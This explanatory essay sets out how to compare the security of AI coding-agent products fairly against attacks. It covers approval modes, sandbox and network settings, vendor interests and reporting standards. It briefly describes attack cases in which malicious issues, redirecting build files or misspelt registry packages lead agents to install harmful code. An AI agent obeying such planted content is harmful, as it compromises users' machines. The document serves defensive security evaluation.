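Approval settings determine how much of a product the test includes. Suppose the model complies with 60% of attacks in two products, but one requires the user's approval before every risky action and the other never does. If the test approves every action automatically, both products have a penetration rate of 60%. If the test instead simulates a user who rejects three quarters of the harmful requests, the rate for the product that requires approval drops to 15%. Both tests are valid, but the first mostly measures the model, while the second depends heavily on an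 assumption about the user.

A fair comparison could run every product twice, once with its defaults and a stated rule for answering approval requests, and once with everything approved. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* showed with its simulated approver that using the same rule in each product doesn't make the products equal.

A sandbox needs more description than "on" or "off". For the scenario with the redirecting build file, Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex CLI full access to the machine and network so that it could reach their test server. This was reasonable for a study of whether the model trusts a suspicious server, but the result doesn't describe Codex with its usual network restrictions, which might have blocked the installation even if the model trusted the server. Vaughan concedes in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* that with full autonomy and network access, the command-line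 version would probably do about as badly as the desktop one.

Test results also depend on which network destinations are permitted. Vaughan's August 6 post on *IssueTrojanBench* recommends allowing only known package registries. That would block an attacker's own server, but not a malicious package published on the main public registry. A suite of attacks that use the attacker's server would show the restriction working almost perfectly, while a suite of malicious packages with misspelt names on the public registry might show no effect. Two testers could therefore both report "network restricted" and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

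### Tests with an interested party

Developers' own results raise the questions about attackers and training discussed earlier, and comparisons with rival products may also be skewed by setup. The vendor usually knows how to configure its own product well and may run a rival's with default settings. Liu and Han mention a company that advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code with its own model in both harnesses. That score measures ability rather than security, and one run of each harness on 445 tasks could not reliably detect a gain that small.

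Companies that sell defences have an interest too. Hyrax, whose product reviews code after an agent has written it, blames the failures in *IssueTrojanBench* on architecture rather than the model. But its own post reports that scores varied with the model, not with the product around it. Code review would catch some of the harmful code these agents leave behind, but it can't stop a malicious package that has already run during installation.

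Bagmar's contact address is at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. This affiliation is less worrying because the study's design is open to inspection. The study reports results both for and against Copilot CLI, uses fixed scoring rules, and includes a promise to release its test projects. Once they are released, outsiders will be able to check the comparison by rerunning it, which most vendors' tests don't allow.

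### The minimum to report

A fair comparison needs two sets of results if the products come with different models. One covers each product as people normally install it, and the other covers every pairing of harness and model that the testers can run, with matching attacks and settings. For both sets, readers need at least the following:

- **Versions and dates:** the version of each harness, the exact name of each model, the days of testing, and a note wherever the product chose the model itself
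- **Settings:** the approval mode and who or what answered requests, the sandbox's limits on files and network, and any non-default option, including reasoning effort and context limits
- **Attacks:** the number of separate seed cases, the harmful actions and delivery vectors, and the models on which anyone tuned the attacks
- **Success rule:** the event that counts as success, such as attempting an installation or completing it, and how the suite treats a late warning
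- **Attempts:** the number of tries per case, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
- **Exposure and ordinary work:** how often the agent read the payload, and how many tasks it finished with and without an attack
- **Judging errors:** sensitivity and specificity for each product, if a language model did any of the scoring
- **Uncertainty:** an interval that respects the grouping of variants by seed, and at least one plain rerun next to the differences between products
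- **Interests:** who ran and paid for the test, and whether any vendor saw the attacks beforehand

Testers should report results for each pairing of harness and model before giving any averages, and the averages being compared must cover the same models. If two products have no model in common, testers can still report which product did better on these attacks, but they can't attribute the difference to the harness.
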